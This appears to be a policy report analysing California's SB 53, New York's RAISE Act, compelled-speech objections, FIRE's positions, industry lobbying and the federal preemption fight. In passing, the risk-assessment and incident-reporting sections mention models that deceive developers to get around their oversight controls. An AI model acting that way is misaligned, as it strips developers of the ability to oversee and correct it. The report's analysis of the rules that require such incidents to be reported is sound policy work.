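SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the thresholds at which they consider a model's capabilities dangerous. The state's best argument is that a framework is a company policy, and the Ninth Circuit suggested in the social-media case that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have. SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds. Most of the framework requirement follows Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators ask for facts instead of judgements and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

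A challenger would reply that California chose the subjects developers must address, including the risk that a model will get around the company's own oversight. Some developers may regard this risk as science fiction, but they would still have to write, publish and follow a plan for it. That gives a sceptical company a reasonable complaint, though describing its cybersecurity practices does not raise the same problem. The state could also note that a developer may explain its scepticism in the framework. Weapons that could kill more than 50 people are also a less divisive category of harm than hate speech or racism.

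The duty to follow the framework regulates what the company does, just as consumer law holds a business to its advertised promises, so a compelled-speech claim fits it poorly.

### Assessing catastrophic risk

The risk-assessment requirements are the part of these laws most vulnerable to compelled-speech objections. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new model. These assessments, like the reports required by SB 261, involve predictions about events that may never happen. FIRE has objected on similar grounds to mandated risk assessments in other AI bills.

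The assessments also cover what other people might do. The Ninth Circuit held that disclosures about supply-chain emissions were not commercial speech because they concerned "diffuse third-party conduct". A developer could make the same argument about having to assess misuse of its model, particularly an open-weight model that strangers have modified. This turns the old complaint about being held responsible for other people's actions into a fairly good free-speech argument.

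Some differences from SB 261 favour the AI laws. Reports under SB 261 cover how outside conditions would affect a company's finances, whereas disclosures under SB 53 cover the company's own product. If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the test and the score are facts, even if the conclusion is a judgement. Customers may want to know those facts before buying. A court could therefore treat the test results like reports on a company's own emissions, and only the broader predictions like reports under SB 261.

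Even if strict scrutiny applied, California would have a stronger interest than it had in the climate case, since preventing mass deaths is clearly compelling. It would still have to show that nothing less intrusive would work. In *Sanchez*, the court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own published safety policy. A challenger could cite this to show that voluntary reporting works. But Anthropic argued that, without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

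Courts are suspicious of laws that force speakers to express opinions, which makes a light disclosure law harder to defend on speech grounds than some heavier laws that regulate conduct. If opponents won on this argument, they might encourage legislators to return to direct regulation, which tells developers which risks they may not take, as SB 1047 did. That would be an odd alternative for the industry to recommend, because it is the kind of bill opponents liked least.

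### Reporting an incident

The duty to report incidents is the easiest to defend. A report under SB 53 gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. These are mostly facts about the past, like those in a company's report on its own emissions. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and California exempts it from public-records requests. This confidentiality reduces the risk that the public will mistake a state-required statement for the company's own message, though the First Amendment may still apply.

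One category of incident requires more judgement. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and engineers could disagree about whether an event meets that description. The RAISE Act used a similar idea more broadly. Its safety incidents included events that created a demonstrably increased risk of critical harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. These reports are still easier to defend than a forecast because a developer has to describe something that happened.

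A successful challenge may invalidate only part of a law. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit left in force the requirement that companies report their own emissions but objected to the rest. It asked the trial court to decide whether SB 253 could survive without the supply-chain reports. A court could likewise block SB 53's requirement for public risk assessments and keep its requirement for incident reports.

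### a16z's legal primer

The venture-capital firm a16z took up the compelled-speech argument after both bills had passed their legislatures. Its *AI and the First Amendment* is the third part of a series in which Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, interviewed the appellate lawyers Allon Kedem, Paul Mezzina and William Jay. They recorded it on 18 November 2025, the day the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261. The first two parts covered federal preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault introduced free speech as "another potential concern" to cover briefly in the time left.

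Mezzina, a lawyer, drew the usual distinction between factual statements and opinions on controversial subjects. Jay, also a lawyer, thought a government warning, such as a notice telling people how long they have been using an AI service, would be the hardest to challenge. Such a notice is clearly the government's message, so the company doesn't have to say anything it disagrees with.

Perault then asked about disclosures of safety practices, the question closest to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Kedem answered with the social-media cases, saying that definitions of harmful speech are rarely neutral and that a company's message changes when it has to describe its rules in the government's words. This is a good account of those cases, but none of the lawyers explained how far that reasoning applies to weapons or cyberattacks, and none mentioned either act by name.

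They were also unsure whether building a model is itself expression. Mezzina compared a model to a radio station that plays the top 40 songs. The station uses a simple algorithm, but a court would probably still object if the government ordered it to play classical music. He acknowledged the opposing view that a developer is only building a machine. Kedem noted that developers often call their models black boxes, which makes it harder to say that they chose a particular answer. But they also deliberately stop models from reproducing song lyrics, which looks more like an editorial decision.

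a16z's written introduction was less cautious than its guests on one point. It said that a disclosure law might be unconstitutional if its costs made it harder for companies to compete with larger rivals. The *Zauderer* test does forbid unduly burdensome disclosures, but the usual concern is that the burden will discourage or drown out speech. None of the three lawyers mentioned competition. The firm seems to have added its familiar argument about start-ups to a test designed for something else.

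In August 2024, a16z's main legal letter against SB 1047 led with interstate commerce and mentioned free speech only in a footnote. Fifteen months later, the firm gave the First Amendment a separate episode. This change is consistent with tactical borrowing, since a16z showed little interest in the free-speech argument until disclosure laws made it useful. But a lawyer with no tactical motive would also have advised differently on a different kind of law, especially after the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decisions. The firm also still put the Commerce Clause first.

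If a16z borrowed the argument, it could have taken it from trade associations, which had been using it in court for some time, rather than from a civil-liberties group. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) filed a brief in the child-safety case in February 2024, arguing that California was restricting how online services display and recommend lawful content. Chamber of Progress filed another brief in the same case with the First Amendment Coalition, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation and the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people. This alliance between industry and free-expression groups formed over children's access to online content, and none of those three nonprofits signed the R Street letter on the RAISE Act.

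The California Chamber of Commerce was already making the compelled-speech argument in its lawsuit to overturn California's climate disclosure laws when SB 53 went through the legislature. After the Ninth Circuit blocked one of those laws, SB 261, in November 2025, the group wrote in *Ninth Circuit Court Pauses Enforcement of Senate Bill 261* (2025) that companies would otherwise have had to "engage in speech that can’t be undone". Yet the long extracts from its SB 53 letters in two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection make no First Amendment claim. The committee's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), also quotes Chamber of Progress on "forced transparency", but the trade association was worried about business secrets and attackers, not free speech.

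One possible reason for the lack of a speech objection is that the California Chamber of Commerce had registered as "oppose unless amended" and wanted particular changes. Objecting to all mandatory reporting on constitutional grounds would have made it awkward to negotiate the details of the reports, and the group could save that objection for a lawsuit. Committee staff may have left out a passage on speech, but they quoted the letters at such length that they would probably have included a major argument.

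NetChoice used speech arguments against other California bills in the same session. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, it asked him to veto five other bills, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills*. In that request, NetChoice (2025) objected to required warning labels on social media, which it said wrongly treated constitutionally protected expression like a carcinogen. SB 53 was not on the list, but Newsom may already have signed it by then.

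No civil-liberties group registered opposition to SB 53 with the Assembly committee. The committee's September list of supporters and opponents does not include EFF, the ACLU or FIRE. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted amendments to SB 1047, supported SB 53.

### How SB 53 changed before signature

The Assembly committee made SB 53 stricter before legislators narrowed it. In July, Wiener agreed to amendments that added an audit requirement, which legislators later dropped, and required developers to publish the capability thresholds they used. The amendments would also have required the bill's most opinion-like disclosures, in which developers explained why their evidence supported their conclusions about risk and why they had decided to release a model.

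Many of them were gone by 5 September. Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and several changes affected its exposure to a free-speech challenge:

| Change to SB 53 | Related objection from industry | Effect on a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish summaries of risk assessments and no longer have to explain each release decision | Too much detail would help attackers and competitors | Removes some of the forced opinion |
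| Assessments of models used only inside the company go to the state in confidence | Publication could expose secrets and security weaknesses | Reduces forced public speech |
| Most reportable incidents must involve actual harm | The definitions were vague | Makes reports more factual |
| The ban on misleading statements excludes reasonable statements made in good faith | The ban needed a standard of intent | Protects honest mistakes about risk |

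The last change comes closest to a traditional free-speech concern, because a company that faces penalties for any false statement may avoid saying anything about an uncertain subject. But the California Chamber of Commerce presented its request as a point about intent. It asked legislators to punish only intentional or perhaps reckless falsehoods, and they gave it a weaker protection.

The changes made SB 53 easier to defend under the First Amendment, but the industry asked for them on other grounds. Wiener's staff or the legislature's lawyers may have had the Ninth Circuit's decisions in mind, though the published analyses would not necessarily show it. The analyses do show that complaints about security and vagueness were enough to get the bill changed.

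Other amendments had little to do with speech. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the bill covered. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained about the last two provisions. In September it still wanted further changes, including a 60-day period to correct violations and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that other people had substantially modified.

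As with SB 1047, some objections were out of date. Chamber of Progress's July analysis objects to a $100 million threshold based on the cost of computing. The bill's text at the time used only the amount of computing, and the amendment under discussion added a threshold of $100 million in *revenue*. In August, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) was still circulating a complaint about measuring computing by cost.

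### How the RAISE Act changed before signature

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the agreement cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A bill introduced on 6 January 2026 set out the detailed changes, which brought the Act largely into line with SB 53. New York's final requirements omit the yearly audit that the R Street coalition had opposed.

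NetChoice's speech objection does not seem to have influenced the agreement. Hochul said in her signing memo that the agreement added a requirement to publish frameworks "with standardized criteria", which gives the state more control over what developers must say. A governor worried about compelled speech would probably have reduced that control. Standardized criteria make companies easier to compare, but they also resemble the state-chosen categories that troubled the Ninth Circuit in the social-media case.

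One change did address a complaint from the open-source side, the AI Alliance's objection that developers of open models do not control how people use them. If someone unconnected with the developer has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. The change also helps the state defend against a compelled-speech claim, because a developer can say it doesn't know what a stranger did with its model instead of having to guess. Davis Wright Tremaine still thought the federal government might challenge the Act's disclosure duties as compelled speech following President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

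## FIRE's case against broad AI bills, 2024 to 2026

FIRE has opposed compelled speech, starting on university campuses, since long before the argument was useful to AI companies. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, presented its free-speech case about AI to a House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government on 6 February 2024, almost five weeks before Chamber of Progress wrote its first letter against SB 1047. According to FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024), he warned that a regulatory panic could let a few Americans decide which ideas and questions the rest may explore "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment.'" He compared AI to the printing press, which greatly disrupted Europe but contributed more to knowledge in the long run. He also worried that governments would use AI to censor the internet more efficiently.

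### The argument

FIRE starts from the claim that AI is a tool for expression. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel for AI, told Kentucky legislators that the Constitution protects people who design, deploy or use AI systems to communicate or look for information (Coleman, 2026). He argued that developers have rights because they make editorial choices about how a model answers, and that users have rights because the First Amendment also protects receiving information and speaking anonymously.

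Including users makes the argument stronger than relying on code-as-speech alone. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether model weights are speech. Even if a court decided they are not, a user could still complain that the state had cut off access to lawful information.

FIRE then argues that existing law already covers most of the harm. Fraud, defamation, forgery and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be*, from March 2025, has some good evidence for this. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's attorney general issued guidance on how the state's civil-rights and consumer laws apply to AI, and New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts published similar guidance. If existing laws can punish wrongdoers, a new one may do little except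 burden everyone else.

The last step concerns incentives. A developer cannot predict everything its model will produce. If it faces a large fine for each unlawful answer and earns almost nothing from any single lawful one, it will block many lawful answers to be safe, and users will rarely find out what they missed. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a law would stock only books they had read.

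*Smith* was about liability without fault, however, and many AI bills require only reasonable care. FIRE's March 2025 article describes that standard as making developers liable if there is "a greater than 50% chance" that they could reasonably have prevented discrimination. This seems to confuse how sure a civil court must be of the facts, which is "more likely than not", with reasonable care, which concerns what precautions a sensible developer would take. A developer that took those precautions would not be liable just because its model produced a bad answer. Some over-blocking would still be likely, because nobody knows yet what precautions a jury would expect.

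The claim that AI is expressive can also be taken too far. Nico Perrino, FIRE's executive vice president, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*California and other states are rushing to regulate AI*, 2024) that the First Amendment protects the printing press as firmly as the text it prints, and that the same standard should apply to AI. But the First Amendment doesn't exempt a newspaper's printing plant from the building code. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a more moderate view at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She thought that some of what developers do is expressive, but rejected the idea that either everything or nothing about AI is speech.

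### The bills FIRE had in mind

In January 2025, FIRE (2025) applied the argument to the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). The bill would have made developers, distributors and deployers liable for AI systems that might introduce a risk of "algorithmic discrimination". It would also have created a state AI council and required developers to publish regular risk reports. FIRE predicted that developers would "handicap" their models to avoid any recommendation that someone might consider discriminatory or merely offensive. It said it had seen the same thing happen at universities, where broad readings of anti-discrimination law had discouraged students and faculty from speaking.

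There is fairly good evidence that FIRE agreed with the tech industry on principle. Its argument about TRAIGA grew out of campus disputes in which no AI company had a stake. FIRE also objected to HB 149, the bill that TRAIGA's sponsor introduced to replace it, which would have banned AI systems that intentionally discriminate against political viewpoints. FIRE thought this ban conflicted with a 2024 Supreme Court decision on social media, whereas a group that only wanted to please conservatives might have welcomed it.

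Coleman surveyed that year's state bills in February 2025, in FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. He sorted them into three kinds:

- Labelling bills, such as Washington's HB 1170, which required a hidden marker in AI-generated images, video and audio. FIRE testified against it.
- Bans on deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images or recordings of real people. North Dakota's HB 1320, which failed, would have made it a crime even to possess one without the consent of the person depicted.
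- Election bills, of which Coleman named 15, including one in Vermont that he thought would let candidates sue people for reposting a meme.

All of these bills regulate what people make or share, so the First Amendment applies to them much more obviously than to a company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Coleman's Kentucky testimony in January 2026 focused on similar measures: limits on who may use a chatbot and what it may answer, bans on generating lawful content, identity checks, and compulsory labels. He also asked legislators to revise the disclosure and assessment requirements in a Kentucky law, SB 4, because they applied to expressive uses of AI.

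Coleman's slides for the same hearing, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), come closer to addressing the frontier AI bills. They list "risk assessments" among the disclosures that raise compelled-speech problems, along with watermarks, labels and notices. Coleman adds that courts often reject compelled disclosures that are "subjective, editorial, or overly burdensome", and advises legislators to avoid "AI-specific regulatory regimes". Read literally, that advice would rule out SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But it is only a few words long and the slides don't name any of the three, so it is weak evidence of a position on any one of them.

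Most of the examples in FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) were again deepfake, chatbot and labelling bills. The article also criticised "broad, overarching" bills that put developers under extensive government oversight and made them liable for other people's misuse. It warned that such laws could lead developers to "restrict model capabilities" as well as suppress lawful outputs. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted some capabilities restricted, so FIRE and the safety advocates disagree about the aim of such laws as well as their drafting.

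### FIRE's record on the frontier AI bills

Searches for FIRE statements on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act found only a passing mention of SB 1047 in the March 2025 article, published after Newsom had vetoed the bill. The article describes it as a California bill "focusing on liability for 'hazardous capabilities'" and quotes Newsom's veto message approvingly. The term "hazardous capabilities" came from early drafts and was not in the version Newsom vetoed, which suggests that FIRE had not followed the bill closely. A general search on FIRE and frontier models found nothing about SB 315, but this is weaker evidence that FIRE has not commented on it, because the search did not use the bill's name.

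FIRE was following California's AI legislation at the time. In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, he signed two laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. FIRE called AB 2839 "scary" because it required comedians to label parody. When Newsom signed AB 2655, FIRE asked how many unconstitutional laws a state could enact in one day. FIRE said nothing about SB 1047, so it should not be counted as an opponent or a supporter of the bill.

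### Catastrophic-risk plans and incident reports

FIRE's general argument may apply to the later laws whether or not FIRE has applied it to them. Mayer Brown (2025) counts four main duties in SB 53, all of which require publishing information or reporting it to the state.

The argument about incentives hardly applies to these duties, because SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking its own rules, such as by failing to publish a report, and does not make them liable for what their models produce. A developer might still weaken a model to make its published test results look better, but that would be its own choice.

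SB 1047 was different, and FIRE could have made a strong case against it. The bill would have banned some releases and let the state sue over harm, so a cautious developer might have made its model refuse ordinary questions about biology or computer security that students and defenders needed answered.

The argument that existing laws are enough is also weak here. It works for fraud because a victim can often identify the fraudster and recover the money. Suing afterwards is little use if an attack has killed thousands of people, and the attacker may be dead or impossible to find. Laws against fraud and defamation also don't require developers to tell the state when a model has evaded their controls. FIRE accepts that legislators may fill real gaps with narrow laws, and a supporter could reasonably describe SB 53's incident-reporting duty as such a law.

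FIRE's advice to wait has a similar problem. The March 2025 article quotes President Calvin Coolidge's remark that nine out of ten troubles "will run into the ditch before they reach you". Waiting makes much less sense if the damage from the tenth can't be repaired. To explain why AI was especially vulnerable to regulation, the article also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's suggestion that 2025 and 2026 might be the last years in which to pass laws before AI has "qualitatively transformative capabilities". But if Ball was right, a state that took FIRE's advice might have had no law ready when it needed one.

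FIRE's argument applies best to compelled speech. In a January 2025 statement, FIRE objected to TRAIGA's risk reports only where they covered a model's "expressive output" or the use of AI for protected expression. Some of SB 53 falls outside that objection. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a developer's framework must cover how it secures unreleased model weights, and protecting them from theft has little to do with expressing ideas. Testing whether a model will give someone instructions for making a pathogen is harder to classify, because the instructions are words. But SB 53 only requires the developer to report how it assessed that risk, whereas TRAIGA might have required it to say whether an answer was offensive or biased.

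In his February 2025 survey, Coleman took the stricter view that the First Amendment generally forbids the government to compel speech, "whether that speech is an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata". He recognised limited exceptions, such as for uncontroversial facts in commercial speech. An incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services is not advertising, so on this view even a short factual report could face a demanding test. The Ninth Circuit was more permissive in November 2026, when it let California require companies to report their own emissions. Coleman's view might also threaten rules requiring airlines to report accidents and drug companies to report side effects, which few people regard as censorship.

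An opponent of SB 53 could adapt another argument from the survey. Coleman wrote that the threat from election deepfakes was "hypothetical", since no AI-generated material had affected an American election, and that this weakened the state's case for restricting them. The argument would be weaker against SB 53. Although nobody has used AI to kill thousands of people either, a state has a much better reason to prepare for mass deaths before the first case, and requiring a plan restricts speech far less than banning a video does.

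SB 53 also protects employees who want to speak about danger, which a free-speech group might be expected to like. According to Latham & Watkins, it bars companies from retaliating against whistleblowers and lets employees sue and recover their legal fees if a company violates their rights.

### FIRE's polls

FIRE has supported its position with two polls that it sponsored. For the first, described in FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), Morning Consult interviewed 2,005 registered voters online about AI in political campaigns between 13 and 15 May 2025, with a margin of error of two percentage points. When they had to choose, 47% put protecting free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content got through, and 37% preferred to stop deceptive content. A larger share, 63%, agreed that free speech should be the government's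 main priority when it makes laws on the use of AI. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the forced choice is probably the better measure of voters' views.

In the same poll, 60% thought sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it. That is hard to reconcile with the full headline of FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics*, which claims they are "more worried about government censorship". The article relies on a different question, in which 45% were extremely or very concerned that officials could abuse election rules to suppress criticism.

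The Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth conducted the second poll between 20 and 27 January 2026, asking 1,000 Americans questions that FIRE designed. The margin of error was three points. FIRE (2026) reported that 92% thought it at least "somewhat" important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. This figure is weak evidence of what people think about any particular bill, because the question did not ask them to give anything up. The poll also found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation of human-made expression that uses AI. Slightly more people were strongly concerned about everyday use (41%) than about this regulation (35%).

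FIRE's announcements of the two polls mention no questions about catastrophic risk, safety plans or incident reports. The results are some evidence that voters distrust government control of political speech, but they do not show that voters oppose SB 53.

### Measures that companies supported

The best test of FIRE's independence from the industry is how it behaves when technology companies support a restriction on speech. This has happened at least twice:

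| Measure | FIRE | Technology companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (federal, digital replicas) | Opposed | OpenAI, YouTube, IBM and TikTok supported it; CCIA and Engine opposed the 2024 version |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, intimate images) | Criticised as dangerously vague | Meta, Amazon, Google, X and TechNet supported it |
| Minnesota chatbot proposals | Criticised | NetChoice opposed one of them |
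| RAISE Act | No statement found | NetChoice asked for a veto, partly on compelled-speech grounds |

The NO FAKES Act would let people control realistic digital copies of their voice or likeness, and their heirs could hold that right for up to 70 years after the person's death. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* gives the example of a teacher who uses AI to make a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The bill exempts historical works, but not those that falsely suggest the person really took part, so the teacher might have to pay damages. Platforms would also have to remove material quickly after a complaint, and FIRE expected them to "delete first and ask questions never".

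The bill's supporters dispute this. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) points out that the bill excludes some replicas on First Amendment grounds, and that a revised version lets people contest a removal. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026. Earlier that month, FIRE had signed a letter opposing the bill in its current form, with the ACLU, the R Street Institute, EFF and others.

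OpenAI and Google, which owns YouTube, had opposed SB 1047, and IBM had helped launch the AI Alliance, which campaigned against it. All three were willing to accept a law that FIRE considered a serious threat to expression. They had a commercial reason, since the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas and give them a single set of rules. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) quotes TikTok praising its "clear, federal standard".

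The industry was also divided on the NO FAKES Act. The trade association CCIA and Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, had joined EFF in signing a letter against an earlier version of the bill. R Street Institute published the letter in *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* (2024). FIRE did not sign that letter or a similar one that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) sent with the ACLU, EFF and others. FIRE's own critique also defended some AI businesses, warning that the bill's liability for tools "primarily designed" to make replicas could fall on open-source developers and small start-ups. FIRE's opposition was therefore awkward for some large companies but not for the whole industry.

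The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, and opposing such a law is very unpopular. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* quotes a letter of support from Meta, Amazon, Google, X and several trade associations. FIRE accepted that the law had noble intentions but called its "dangerously vague wording" a threat to free speech.

FIRE and the trade associations took the same side on chatbots. In April 2026, NetChoice (2026) told Minnesota legislators that a bill making companies liable for their chatbots would force them to "over-censor or withdraw beneficial tools". Two weeks later, Coleman made much the same argument against the GUARD Act, a federal bill on AI companions, in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), and listed Minnesota among the states with similar proposals. FIRE had used the over-blocking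 argument against TRAIGA more than a year earlier, so the timing is poor evidence that it borrowed from NetChoice.

FIRE does benefit from the industry's litigation. All three precedents in the main table of Coleman's Kentucky slides come from NetChoice's lawsuits over social media. Any free-speech lawyer would cite them because they are among the leading cases, but they exist because a trade association had the money and motive to sue.

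Coleman also disagreed with the industry about what would make a federal law acceptable. He acknowledged that a single national standard has "obvious appeal" for companies that want consistency, but wrote that "consistency isn’t the same as constitutionality". He thought that if Congress copied the speech restrictions in state laws, it would only spread the problem nationwide.

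## The split over federal preemption of state AI laws

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, offered opponents of the frontier AI bills a way to win without fighting each bill separately. Congress considered it twice in 2025 and dropped it both times. President Trump then tried to achieve part of it by executive order. Groups that had made similar complaints about SB 1047 took opposite sides on preemption.

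### The moratorium and the defence bill

The first attempt at federal preemption was a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Frazier and Thierer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, R Street, 2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 14 May, and the full House passed the bill on 22 May.

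The moratorium would have covered hiring software as well as frontier models, because its definition of an "automated decision system" included any process built on statistics or AI whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. A general ban on fraud would therefore have survived, but laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have, because they apply only to AI developers.

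Opponents thought the ban would reach further than its supporters admitted. A coalition letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) warned that the ban would stop state attorneys general, including Alabama's, from bringing cases under their own states' laws. Frazier and Thierer replied that general laws would still apply, but they acknowledged that the bill did not define "regulating" and that courts might have to settle its scope.

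In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but a rule bars provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, probably to satisfy that rule. The Center for American Progress (2025) thought the new wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the research group LawAI read the final drafts more narrowly, concluding that only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new money would have put their existing grants at risk.

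Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years, then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz and others had promoted it for weeks, so the margin probably reflects the collapse of a deal rather than near-unanimous support for state AI laws.

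Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 18 November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard". State attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition, and more than 270 state lawmakers backed them, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A draft executive order against state AI laws began circulating on 19 November, but the White House reportedly held it back while Congress debated the defence bill (Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*).

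Preemption did not make it into the defence bill, and Trump signed the order on 11 December. The order tells federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants and look for existing powers that might override state laws. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, overstated the order's effect by calling it "a federal moratorium". As Bullock explains, a president generally cannot displace state law alone, and Trump did not claim to in the order.

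### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, because developers train a frontier model once and offer it in every state. Legislators in that state answer only to their own voters, although most of the people affected live elsewhere. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with this problem. Someone could accept the full case for AI safety and still think that the New York and California legislatures shouldn't be the ones to decide it.

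Frazier and Thierer also objected to the cost of compliance. They counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, and used the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill to show how separate reports and audits add up, "especially for smaller labs and startups". The count exaggerates the problem, since most bills never become law. The two bills are also poor examples of the burden on small companies, because frontier AI laws place their main duties on large developers. The cost argument is much stronger for a start-up that sells hiring software in thirty states.

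California, New York and Illinois have since made their frontier AI laws more alike by copying each other, although their reporting deadlines and audit rules still differ. A developer can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point, but this gets harder as more states pass their own laws.

Frazier and Thierer argued that a moratorium would not have left people unprotected, because laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply. They cited guidance from the Massachusetts attorney general. FIRE had cited guidance from the same state for the same purpose in March, but the guidance was well known among people who follow AI policy, so this is weak evidence that R Street took the argument from FIRE. Both arguments face the same objection, that existing law deals better with harms a court can compensate than with a catastrophe.

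Some of the historical examples cited in favor of preemption fit better than others. In 1978, Congress stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, and federal standards override many state rules on medicines. But airlines and drug companies remained under federal safety regulators, whereas the moratorium would have removed state AI rules without adding federal ones. The internet laws of the 1990s are closer precedents. In 1998, Congress blocked certain taxes on internet commerce and did not replace them, though a tax law may not be a good guide to handling risks such as biological weapons.

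a16z turned the argument for a national rule into a constitutional one. In September 2025 it published a paper on the Commerce Clause, which Thierer then cited in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. As Bullock describes it, the firm argued that bills such as the RAISE Act would burden trade between states while being unlikely to make anyone much safer. It had made the same case against SB 1047 a year earlier.

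Bullock thinks courts would probably reject a16z's argument. In *Pike*, the case a16z relied on, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that required growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state to help the local industry. The Court noted that the rule was not a safety law, an area where it had long accepted local regulation. Courts also usually let legislatures judge whether a law like the RAISE Act makes people safer. This seriously weakens the case for striking down frontier AI laws in court, but not the policy argument for preemption, because Congress can preempt a state law even if it is constitutional.

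NetChoice supported the executive order on the day Trump signed it. In NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, Patrick Hedger called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" for AI tools. The statement also quoted Trump's complaint that a company cannot be expected to get 50 approvals. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

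### Civil-liberties groups on preemption

EFF opposed preemption from the start, though it acknowledged in May 2025 that many state AI bills did not easily reconcile free speech and innovation with protecting consumers and preventing discrimination. It supported some of these bills and opposed others, but thought a blanket ban on state AI laws would put "a heavy thumb on the scale" for companies. Congress was slow to regulate technology, so a ten-year ban might well have left AI without rules for a decade.

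EFF wrote to Congress again during the fight over the defence bill, saying that a moratorium, or penalties for states with AI laws, would ignore ordinary Americans in favour of "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules" (EFF). It said it would have the same concerns about preemption through a separate bill or an executive order. EFF asked Congress to oppose preemption of "stronger" state laws, which leaves room for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

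When the draft order leaked in November, EFF defended Colorado's AI Act, the law that the draft criticised most. The Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. EFF called it "a limited but crucial step" that needed strengthening. FIRE, which also advocates for free speech, had opposed a Texas bill of the same general kind that January because it thought developers would censor their models.

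Mozilla also opposed preemption. It was among more than 250 organisations that asked Congress to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress, which organised the letter. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) describes the signatories as committed to civil rights, consumer protection and responsible innovation. Mozilla had asked Newsom to find alternatives to SB 1047 a year earlier, but it still wanted states to be able to pass their own AI laws.

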